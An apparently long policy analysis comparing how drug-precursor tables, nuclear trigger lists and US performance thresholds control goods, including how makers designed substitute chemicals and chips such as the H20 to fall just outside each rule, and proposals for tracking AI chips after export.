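Drug makers test named lists much more than weapons programmes do, because they buy chemicals all the time and can try repeatedly to get around them. The best-documented case is 1-phenyl-2-propanone (P-2-P), a precursor of amphetamine and methamphetamine. P-2-P was on Table I from the start, and as it became harder to obtain, makers turned to chemicals they could make it from. The Commission then listed those chemicals too, and INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) records the listings since 2014.

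| Chemical | International control | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| P-2-P | Table I from the start | Yes |
| Phenylacetic acid | Table II from the start, Table I from 2011 | Yes |
| APAAN | Table I from 2014 | None known beyond laboratory reference |
| APAA | Table I from 2019 | None known beyond laboratory reference |
| MAPA | Table I from 2020 | None known beyond laboratory reference |
| P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters | Table I from December 2024 | None known |

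Each listing succeeded against the chemical it named. Traffickers now rarely divert P-2-P or phenylacetic acid from lawful trade, and seizures of APAAN, APAA and MAPA have dwindled. In 2023 no country reported seizing more than about 170 kilograms of MAPA. That year eight countries seized nearly 56 tonnes of the glycidic acid esters, which the Commission had not yet listed. According to the International Narcotics Control Board, this was enough to make about 15 tonnes of amphetamine or methamphetamine.

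The process was less orderly than the table suggests. The INCB had already reported the glycidic acid in 2013, a year before the Commission listed APAAN. Some makers therefore knew of the later substitute before the control on the earlier one began, and the listing of MAPA in 2020 probably gave them a reason to prefer it.

The Commission's listing of two designer precursors of MDMA, 3,4-MDP-2-P methyl glycidic acid and its methyl ester, took effect in November 2019. MDMA makers switched to the ethyl ester, which has only one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the methyl ester but was outside international control. In 2023 five countries seized more than 42 tonnes of the ethyl ester, while seizures of the two listed chemicals came to less than 2.5 tonnes.

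The Commission responded faster this time. The INCB began publishing information about the ethyl ester in 2022, according to the second assessment of INCB (2023), and the listing took effect about two years later. The listing also covered six other esters.

### What the count of substances measures

The INCB runs a communication system through which officials report seizures, thefts and suspicious shipments. In the year to 1 November 2024, they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 different substances. Only 18 of these substances were under international control (12 on Table I and 6 on Table II). Another 38 were on an INCB watch list of chemicals not under international control.

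About 88 per cent of the substances in this count were outside the tables, but the share by quantity of the chemicals reaching drug makers could be different, because each substance counts once however much of it was found. In the first ten months of 2024, officials reported a single 5-kilogram seizure of one designer precursor of MDMA and more than 7 tonnes of the ethyl ester, and each counted as one substance. Fourteen of the 147 substances were cutting agents, fillers and similar materials, which do not replace any precursor. Others were ordinary solvents and reagents that drug makers need whether or not their main precursor is on the list.

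Measuring seizures by weight gives different shares, though equally rough ones. In 2023 governments reported seizing more than 15 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, about 15,500 litres of P-2-P and less than 1 tonne of phenylacetic acid, all listed, compared with the 56 tonnes of unlisted glycidic acid esters. If a litre of P-2-P weighs about a kilogram, the esters made up a little under two-thirds of the total. This is lower than the unlisted share by count, but the true share was probably higher because some of the seized P-2-P had itself come from unlisted chemicals. For the glycidic precursors of MDMA, the unlisted share was around 94 per cent by weight, higher than by count.

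Neither measure includes what the police missed, and the INCB warns that seizures partly reflect how hard the police are looking. The count of 147 is better evidence of how many alternatives drug makers have than of how much they use each one. When chemicals are listed by name, the number of alternatives is more worrying than how much of each is used.

### Listing a family at once

The obvious remedy is to list closely related chemicals before anyone uses them as substitutes. In March 2022 the Commission adopted a resolution encouraging governments to control groups of closely related precursors together, and in 2024 it did this itself, in decisions that INCB called the first of their kind. The 16 designer precursors it listed that year were P-2-P methyl glycidic acid, eight of its esters, and seven esters of 3,4-MDP-2-P methyl glycidic acid.

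Most of these esters had hardly appeared in seizures. For P-2-P methyl glycidic acid, officials had mainly found the acid, its sodium salt and its methyl ester, and they first found the ethyl ester in 2023. It would have been hard to show that drug makers "frequently" used the remaining six esters. The INCB proposed listing the esters in a footnote to the parent chemical because they were closely related to it, and the Commission agreed. This looks like a sensible way to cover the substitutes drug makers would predictably turn to next, under a test based on past use, although a supplier with lawful customers for one of the esters might well have challenged it.

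The Commission still named each ester, so an ester outside the series is not listed. Several governments have written broader definitions. Since September 2024 China has controlled P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and "all its esters". Canada controls the fentanyl precursor 4-piperidone and its derivatives and analogues. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical* (2025) proposed an entry for the acid. The final rule covers the acid's esters, optical and geometric isomers, salts and any combination of these, according to Congress.wiki's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical*. A broad definition can still come late, since the agency made its proposal ten months after the international listing took effect.

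China's definition may matter most, because the government of the main supplying country can control the producer, while other governments have to find the chemical in a container labelled as something else. The glycidic acid shipments reported in 2024 whose origin officials could trace came from China, including Hong Kong. China has also kept adding chemicals. In September 2026 the authorities warned about two more and required permits for exports of 18 listed chemicals to three countries, according to China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026).

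It is too early to tell whether the family listings have ended the series of substitutions. The INCB observed that new substitutes had appeared after earlier controls, but by November 2024 it had not learned of any in response to the family listings. China's control was then only two months old, and the international one had not started.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has covered families of chemicals for longer, defining some entries in its schedules by chemical structure rather than by name. One entry on Schedule 2 covers a large group of phosphorus compounds but exempts fonofos, a pesticide. An exemption like this is workable when a family has one or two commercial members. If it had fifty, the drafters would in effect have to write a second list, of permitted chemicals, and update that one instead.

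### Watch lists and the European proposal

Some unlisted chemicals have too many lawful uses to be practical to list by family. For these the INCB keeps a "limited international special surveillance list", which began with a UN resolution in 1996 and carries no treaty duties. It contains individual chemicals and extended definitions, which cover common derivatives and other substances that makers can readily convert into a listed precursor. In 2024 the INCB sent governments a list of specific substances that fall within those definitions, so that officials would not need to work out the chemistry themselves.

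Only governments can see the watch list, according to the INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. The secrecy makes sense because a published list would tell drug makers which substitutes officials already know about. But it also means a small chemical trader has to learn from a government office that an order is suspicious. Governments can notify each other of shipments of unlisted chemicals, but by November 2024 only 15 exporting governments had done so. Most of the importers' objections concerned common substances such as caustic soda and acetic acid, which the INCB does not consider feasible to monitor tightly. It advises officials to work with companies to spot unusual orders instead.

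In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating designer precursors as a separate legal category. Two existing EU regulations, one for trade inside the EU and one for trade with other countries, divide scheduled chemicals into four categories and place no binding duties on anyone who handles unscheduled ones. The EU can update its schedules faster than the UN, but it still has to identify each chemical before controlling it. In June 2024 it brought 13 of the glycidic esters under its strictest controls, six months before the international listing took effect.

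According to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, the proposal would merge the two regulations and add special rules for designer precursors, which it treats as drug precursors with no known legitimate use except research and innovation. It would also simplify the rules for chemicals with a lawful market, and the Commission expects this to save companies and authorities about €25 million a year. If officials can deal strictly with designer precursors, they have less reason to burden companies that trade in other chemicals.

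The European Union (2026) notified the World Trade Organization of the proposal in February. The proposal needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026) reports that it was still going through that procedure on 5 June 2026, and the two older regulations remained in force.

### Whether any AI component could be listed this way

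Listing a whole family of related chemicals works only when the relatives have almost no lawful trade. The 16 designer precursors of 2024 had no known legitimate uses and no regular trade, so governments could restrict all of them without harming lawful buyers. The INCB marks 22 of the 28 chemicals that the Commission placed on Table I between 2014 and 2024 as having no known legitimate use. By contrast, governments gave notice of 753 planned shipments of phenylacetic acid in a single year. Restricting every relative of a chemical like that would stop a good deal of ordinary commerce.

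A second condition, which chemists can take for granted, is that the family can be defined in a few words and membership can be tested. "All esters of this acid" is a precise class even though nobody has made most of its members, and a laboratory can check whether a chemical belongs to it.

AI chips meet neither condition well. The closest thing to a designer precursor is a chip redesigned to fall just under an export limit. Both products exist because of a rule, but customers buy the chip openly and use it for search engines, advertising and scientific research as well as for training large models. Related chips are even more widely used. Nvidia has built gaming cards and data-centre cards around the same processor, so an entry for the processor and everything derived from it would cover many home gaming computers. Listing chips by name would be weaker than listing chemicals by name, because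 a manufacturer chooses its product's name and can release a slightly different chip under a new one.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in most advanced AI chips, seems easier to list because it has few other uses and an engineer can identify it easily. A government that lists it still has to decide which buyers to refuse, since nearly all of them make or use AI chips for ordinary, lawful business. The same is true of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

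Some model weights meet the first condition. Offenders have tuned image models specifically to produce sexual images of children, and such a model has no lawful market. In February 2025 the UK government introduced a bill to make possessing one a crime. A similar rule could cover other models specialised for a single criminal purpose. General-purpose models, including those that most concern proponents of AI controls, would not be covered because they also have many lawful users.

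The second condition is a problem even for the specialised models. A regulator could identify a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, but altering a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Further training would change all the numbers a little and leave the model just as harmful. This is like replacing a methyl ester with an ethyl ester, except that it takes minutes and doesn't require a factory. No structural description of the weights would cover all the variants, so the law has to describe what the model is for or what it does.

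Training techniques are further still from meeting either condition. Even methods for removing a published model's safety training have lawful users, including researchers who study how robust that training is.

The tiers of the Chemical Weapons Convention transfer to chips more easily than its lists of named chemicals do. A government could treat AI chips like Schedule 3 chemicals, with no duties for small holdings, a declaration above one quantity and inspections above a much larger one. A university with a few hundred chips would fall below the first threshold, and a data centre with a hundred thousand would be far above the second. The government would not have to decide that the chips were illegitimate, just as the convention's drafters did not decide that phosgene was. It would have to stop owners from splitting a large holding among several companies. Chips are easier to split this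 way than a chemical plant is, because a network can link chips that different companies own.

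## Equipment "especially designed or prepared": the nuclear trigger lists

A laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, but there is no comparable test for a pump. Many parts of a nuclear plant look like parts of an oil refinery, and a few are identical. When the Zangger Committee drew up its list for article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it therefore kept the treaty's criterion and defined equipment by what its maker had "especially designed or prepared" it to do.

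### What a listed item triggers

The committee completed its first list in 1974, and the IAEA published it that September. The list was short, covering reactors and some of their main components, a few materials such as heavy water, and plants for making or reprocessing fuel. Uranium enrichment had one general entry, for any equipment, other than analytical instruments, that was especially designed or prepared to separate uranium isotopes. Stewart cites a description from that time that called the committee's work the lowest common denominator.

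A supplier may sell a listed item once the buyer's government has accepted the committee's conditions, chiefly IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material that the item will process, use or produce. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members on any terms. A ban is simpler to apply, but the supplier learns nothing more about the buyer after refusing. A conditional sale lets inspectors into a plant they might otherwise have no right to enter, and it gives the buyer less reason to build everything itself. But the conditions have to last as long as the equipment does. A government that expels the inspectors keeps the reactor, and the NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, a right North Korea invoked when it announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

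Although equipment triggers the conditions, inspectors mostly count material. For each plant they take the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end of the period. A gap larger than the measurement error means material may have left without a record. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras so they do not have to be present all the time.

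### How the suppliers revised the conditions and the list

The guidelines that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published in 1978 covered France, whose absence had been the committee's most obvious weakness. They also required buyers to protect the material physically and to get the supplier's consent before a supplied plant enriched uranium above 20 per cent. The condition on resale was extended to items derived from supplied plants. Suppliers promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

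Because France had refused wider safeguards, a government could still run an inspected foreign-supplied reactor beside an uninspected one of its own. According to Stewart, British officials looked for a way round the refusal in August 1975 by exploring a "contamination" rule, which would have placed any facility that handled safeguarded material under safeguards. American officials doubted the rule would work but hoped the French would dislike it enough to accept a compromise. France accepted neither the rule nor a compromise.

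The members also failed to agree on controls for dual-use goods, which they called grey areas. They discussed these goods between 1975 and 1977, and then the meetings stopped.

The dual-use list of 1992 filled this gap, with separate and looser guidelines. A supplier does not demand IAEA inspections in return for a machine tool, because most machine tools go to factories with no nuclear material to inspect. Strictly speaking, then, only the older list is a trigger list. For a dual-use item, the supplier's government should refuse the sale if the buyer would use the item in a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

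France was by then about to join the NPT, so in the same year the members could at last require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. They allowed exceptions on safety grounds and for existing contracts. This closed the gap in the 1978 guidelines, but it would not have stopped Iraq. Iraq was already a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, but it hid its weapons work at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state gives inspectors more information and access beyond its declared nuclear sites.

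The full-scope condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the treaty. Members soon worried about compliance. Stewart mentions concern over Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India in 1994.

In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the NSG exempted India from the condition. India undertook to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civil ones under safeguards, and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and they were right, since India put 14 of its 22 reactors on the civil side. Critics replied that India could now fuel its civil reactors with imported uranium and save its own for weapons. The exemption also damaged the bargain with other states, which had given up the option of nuclear weapons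 and opened all their plants to inspection, because India could now buy reactors without doing either. China soon agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, saying that an agreement from before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered them.

### A part just below the specification

The words "especially designed or prepared" work well for an item with a single market, such as a reactor pressure vessel, because its maker cannot plausibly deny knowing what it is for. A manufacturer also cannot escape the test by making the product slightly worse, as it could with a performance threshold.

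Inverters, electrical devices that control the speed of a motor, are a harder case because lifts and many other machines contain them. Only inverters with a particularly high operating frequency are suited to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy some.

Suppose a buyer orders industrial inverters that run slightly below the frequency a centrifuge needs. The manufacturer designed them for textile mills, so they are not "especially designed" for enrichment. If the buyer asks for a modification, the manufacturer may have "prepared" them for enrichment, but an official would have to show that enrichment was the reason for the change. The buyer may say the change is for a faster loom, or may order the standard model and modify it at home. The manufacturer might sincerely believe it needed no licence, and on a fair reading of the list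 it might be right.

British officials ended up relying on a different test. In October 1978 they decided to put inverters under export control. Stewart quotes an official in the Department of Trade who accepted this reluctantly, and who assumed that the government would refuse licences only for inverters that could work with centrifuges and were likely to be used with them. That test depends on the inverter's performance and its end user, not on what the maker intended. The dual-use list of 1992 made the same compromise for a much wider range of goods.

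Unfinished pieces raise a different problem. A metal tube that has been cut but not yet machined might become part of a centrifuge or part of a hydraulic press. Each further operation narrows its possible uses until only one is left. American export rules for military parts cover castings, forgings and other unfinished pieces once their shape, material or function clearly identifies them, but buyers can still buy a piece one operation before that stage. The nuclear suppliers have never settled the matter. In a general note to the NSG's 1978 list, governments agreed not to let trade in component parts defeat the controls and to keep looking for a workable definition of a component part, and that note is still in the list.

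In 2013 the US Commerce Department took the opposite approach to a similar phrase, "specially designed". Its definition starts broadly and then excludes particular items, including ordinary screws and bolts and parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products. Exporters no longer have to guess what a designer intended. This works because the department could identify harmless parts in advance, which is harder when a part has one dangerous use among many.

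Since October 2023, American chip rules have included a design test, which treats some chips differently depending on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. The test is easy to apply to Nvidia's H100 but harder to apply to a gaming card that customers also install in servers. A test closer to the nuclear one, such as "especially designed to train dangerous models", would cover no commercial chips.

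### How the Khan network bought parts and workshops

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. By Stewart's account, he gave Pakistan Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974 and went home the next year to run the enrichment programme. He knew which European companies supplied Urenco, and by 1977 he was buying from them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

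Most of what he bought was dual-use, so the trigger list did not cover it. The list's one general entry on enrichment equipment gave governments little help with the rest, because a component maker could say it was not selling a centrifuge. Because the NSG was not meeting, Britain had to approach other suppliers one at a time. Its officials approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which they believed made inverters, and then six more countries they thought could make them. They did not approach several others that might also have been able to, including India, China, Brazil and the Soviet Union.

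In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which had a wider membership than the NSG. Stewart sees signs that Britain also hoped to put pressure on Switzerland. In 1984 the committee published a detailed list of centrifuge parts, which made up for the lack of detail in the general entry. But the committee could only interpret the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", so ordinary industrial goods remained uncontrolled by its list.

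Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to other countries, and for Libya it hired workshops to make parts as well as buying them. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components from drawings the network supplied and sent them to a trading company in Dubai. In October 2003 a ship was carrying some of them to Libya when American, British, German and Italian authorities had it diverted to an Italian port. The Malaysian company said it had made only semi-finished components and had understood they were for the oil and gas industry. A workshop in South Africa built piping for the Libyan enrichment plant, and police found the piping in eleven shipping containers in 2004.

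This had causes beyond the wording of the list. The Malaysian parts were especially designed for enrichment, and by then the list described such parts in detail. But the factory that made them had not designed them. It had been given a drawing, a quantity and a cover story, and Malaysia was outside the NSG and did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2010. The work also went ahead in South Africa, which was a member. The design test depends on the maker knowing what the part is for, or on an official who can recognise it, and the network spread its orders so that few people could do either.

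Chipmaking has workshops of this kind too, since most companies that design AI chips pay a foundry to make them. In 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another Chinese design company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC worked from a customer's design, much as the Malaysian factory worked from a drawing. One difference is encouraging, because very few foundries can do such work, while thousands of machine shops could have worked for Khan.

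### Proposals to sell chips on conditions

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows the NPT most closely. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for training the most advanced models, and member countries would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. A state that failed could qualify again later. Belfield argues that governments with strict rules would want such an agreement because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them as tax havens do.

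Belfield would begin with a register in which each advanced chip has a unique identity and sellers report each transfer. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. The next step would be a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, with random audits to check it. Governments would require security features in the chips themselves only after that. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute, but points out that existing export controls already do so.

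*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which Burga wrote for American officials while at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a more modest scheme that attaches the condition to the product instead of the buyer's country. Under a US rule of January 2025, a company in a middle tier of countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence, worth about $42.5 million. These imports had no country-wide limit, so a smuggler could get more chips by setting up shell companies, which takes only days. Burga would cut the allowance to 200 in less trusted countries and restore the full 1,700 for chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had certified as secure. A smuggler would then need 85 companies instead of ten to collect 17,000 uncertified chips.

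To be certified, a chip would have to let its exporter verify that it had not moved to a forbidden destination, or be much less useful for prohibited work such as training certain models. Either feature would have to resist tampering. Burga would not consider certified chips safe to sell to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to defeat such features. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January rule, so his exact figures no longer apply, but a government could attach the same terms to any other allowance.

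Congress has come closest to adopting a condition. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require that exported advanced chips carry a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether anyone has diverted them.

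The committee's text defines that mechanism loosely. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The bill's wording is compatible with both views because it requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day it becomes law.

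By early December 2026 the act was close to passing but was not yet law. In July, when senators moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three measures to the bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was thus preparing to refuse one buyer outright and set conditions for the others, whereas the nuclear suppliers, at least on paper, offered the same terms to every country without nuclear weapons until they made the exception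 for India.

| Scheme | Who or what must qualify | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG trigger list since 1992 | The buyer's country | Safeguards on all its nuclear activities | IAEA inspectors |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The buyer's country | Safeguards on advanced AI training, and tracking of chips | A new international agency |
| Conditional export controls (Burga) | The model of chip | Features that reveal diversion or limit misuse | The exporter, which reports to BIS |
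| Chip Security Act | Each exported advanced chip | A mechanism that can reveal diversion | Depends on the mechanism that the Commerce Department chooses |

### Whether anyone can check a chip after the sale

The most developed method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip uses a secret key to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. Belfield says that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. This greatly understates the round-trip delay, which would be about 70 milliseconds over 7,000 kilometres of cable.

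A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy or the cable route was indirect. To fake a fast answer, a smuggler would need a device near the server that could reply with the chip's key, which is why resistance to tampering matters. Taking a chip offline is much easier, as Burga accepts, but he argues that BIS would then know where to look because the chip had stopped answering. That is convincing if few honest owners disconnect their chips, though some banks and government agencies keep sensitive computers off the internet for security.

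Nvidia has begun to do some of this without a law requiring it. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, and cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia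 from mainland China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, so an auditor who wanted to know which company held a chip would still have to visit.

Nvidia also plans to send inspectors to customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its engineers know the hardware better than any official, but the company would be inspecting its own customers, whereas the IAEA sells nothing to the plants it visits. Each case of smuggling Nvidia found could embarrass it and cost it sales. BIS would be more independent, though Burga describes it as chronically underfunded and understaffed.

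The timing of visits also matters. The Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, and the blogger Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner with advance notice can move things before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. A chip owner is more likely to borrow chips to fill the empty racks, which auditors would detect if they read the numbers on the chips and checked them against a register of unique identities.

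With a register and random visits, inspectors could probably count chips about as reliably as they count fuel rods. Finding out what the chips have done is much harder because a chip, unlike enriched uranium, carries no physical record of its past. Once the owner clears its memory, a chip that has trained a dangerous model is the same as one that has forecast the weather.

Inspectors might instead account for computation as they do for uranium, comparing what a data centre could have done with what its owner declares, but the accounts would have to be very precise. A site with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a model with 100 billion weights, is about half of one per cent of that, so an error of 1 per cent could hide two such runs. Belfield mentions a proposal to send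 a calculation to randomly chosen chips and check whether the results come back on time, which would show whether the chips were busy without revealing the work. This would be useful at a site declared idle, but less so at commercial data centres, which are busy most of the time.

A customer may also use a chip without ever taking possession of it. Chinese AI companies have rented advanced chips in data centres abroad, where location checks would correctly show the hardware in place. Nuclear suppliers have no equivalent problem because enriched uranium, unlike a chip's output, cannot be sent over the internet. The AI Overwatch Act has a provision on such remote access, while the Chip Security Act deals only with where the chips are.

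Belfield's international agency would look at use as well as location, but he does not expect it soon. The IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on an inspection model, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. He suggests limiting visits to the largest data centres and to randomly chosen racks, where inspectors would check only that nobody had interfered with the monitoring. He also thinks China would probably stay out, at least at first, which would leave the agency without access to the country whose AI programme worries the chip suppliers most.

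Belfield describes a feature that chips could have and reactors lack, a small additional processor that would need a regularly renewed digital certificate. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. If a buyer expelled the inspectors, the supplier could let the certificates lapse, leaving the buyer with hardware of little use. American legislators have been unwilling to go that far. An earlier text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, provided that the bill should not be read as requiring a "kill switch" or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a set area. Nvidia also opposes kill switches. Many foreign buyers would presumably hesitate to build their data centres on chips that Washington could turn off, and those that chose Chinese chips instead would not be subject to any conditions.

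## Performance thresholds for AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has used speed as its main test of which AI chips need an export licence. Officials can look up a chip's speed on a data sheet, whereas they have to infer what its maker designed it for. But because the limit is published, manufacturers know exactly how slow a chip must be to avoid it.

### Total processing performance and performance density

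The current definitions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

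Chipmakers sometimes advertise speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts only the speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its H200 with sparsity, so the speed used to calculate the chip's TPP is half that.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with non-planar transistors. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second on 826 mm² of silicon, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists 989 trillion operations a second and 814 mm² for the processor that the H100 and H200 share. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives 148 trillion for the H20. The densities of the H100 and H20 match those in TweakTown's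 *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

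### The 2022 limits, and two chips made to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored 4,800 or more on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because the thousands of chips in a training run constantly pass results to one another. The A100 was 4 per cent over the performance limit and exactly at the link-speed limit, which suggests that officials set both with that chip in mind. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant gave a good reason not to.

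A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. Within weeks it announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reports the same figure. The H800 followed in 2023. It calculated as fast as an H100, at more than three times the 4,800 limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

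BIS later concluded that chips not covered by its first limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Slower links between chips were a modest handicap, since engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

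In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added performance density. It wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a manufacturer cut an H100 into quarters. Each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the new limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
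|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with denial presumed |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with denial presumed |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Allowed if BIS, notified in advance, does not object |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Allowed if BIS, notified in advance, does not object |
| All other combinations | | No licence under this entry |

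The notification tier is a sensible addition because it gives officials 25 days to review a borderline chip before it is exported. But companies can still design chips that fall just below the thresholds. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 limit for chips at that TPP level. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips within weeks of the new rule, and described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

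The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, so Chinese buyers lost much more speed under the 2023 limits than under the 2022 limits. The loss was smaller for running models than for training them, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading model weights from memory, and BIS had set no limit on memory speed. SemiAnalysis found that one of the new chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. This was presumably the H20, whose memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35.

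### Why the buyer's market matters

Speed alone does not separate AI chips from gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 3,120 and a density of about 8.2, which would put it in the strictest tier. To avoid this, BIS exempted chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". It explained that the lower limits would otherwise cover a growing number of ordinary chips. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the one in the RTX 4090, went into the notification tier.

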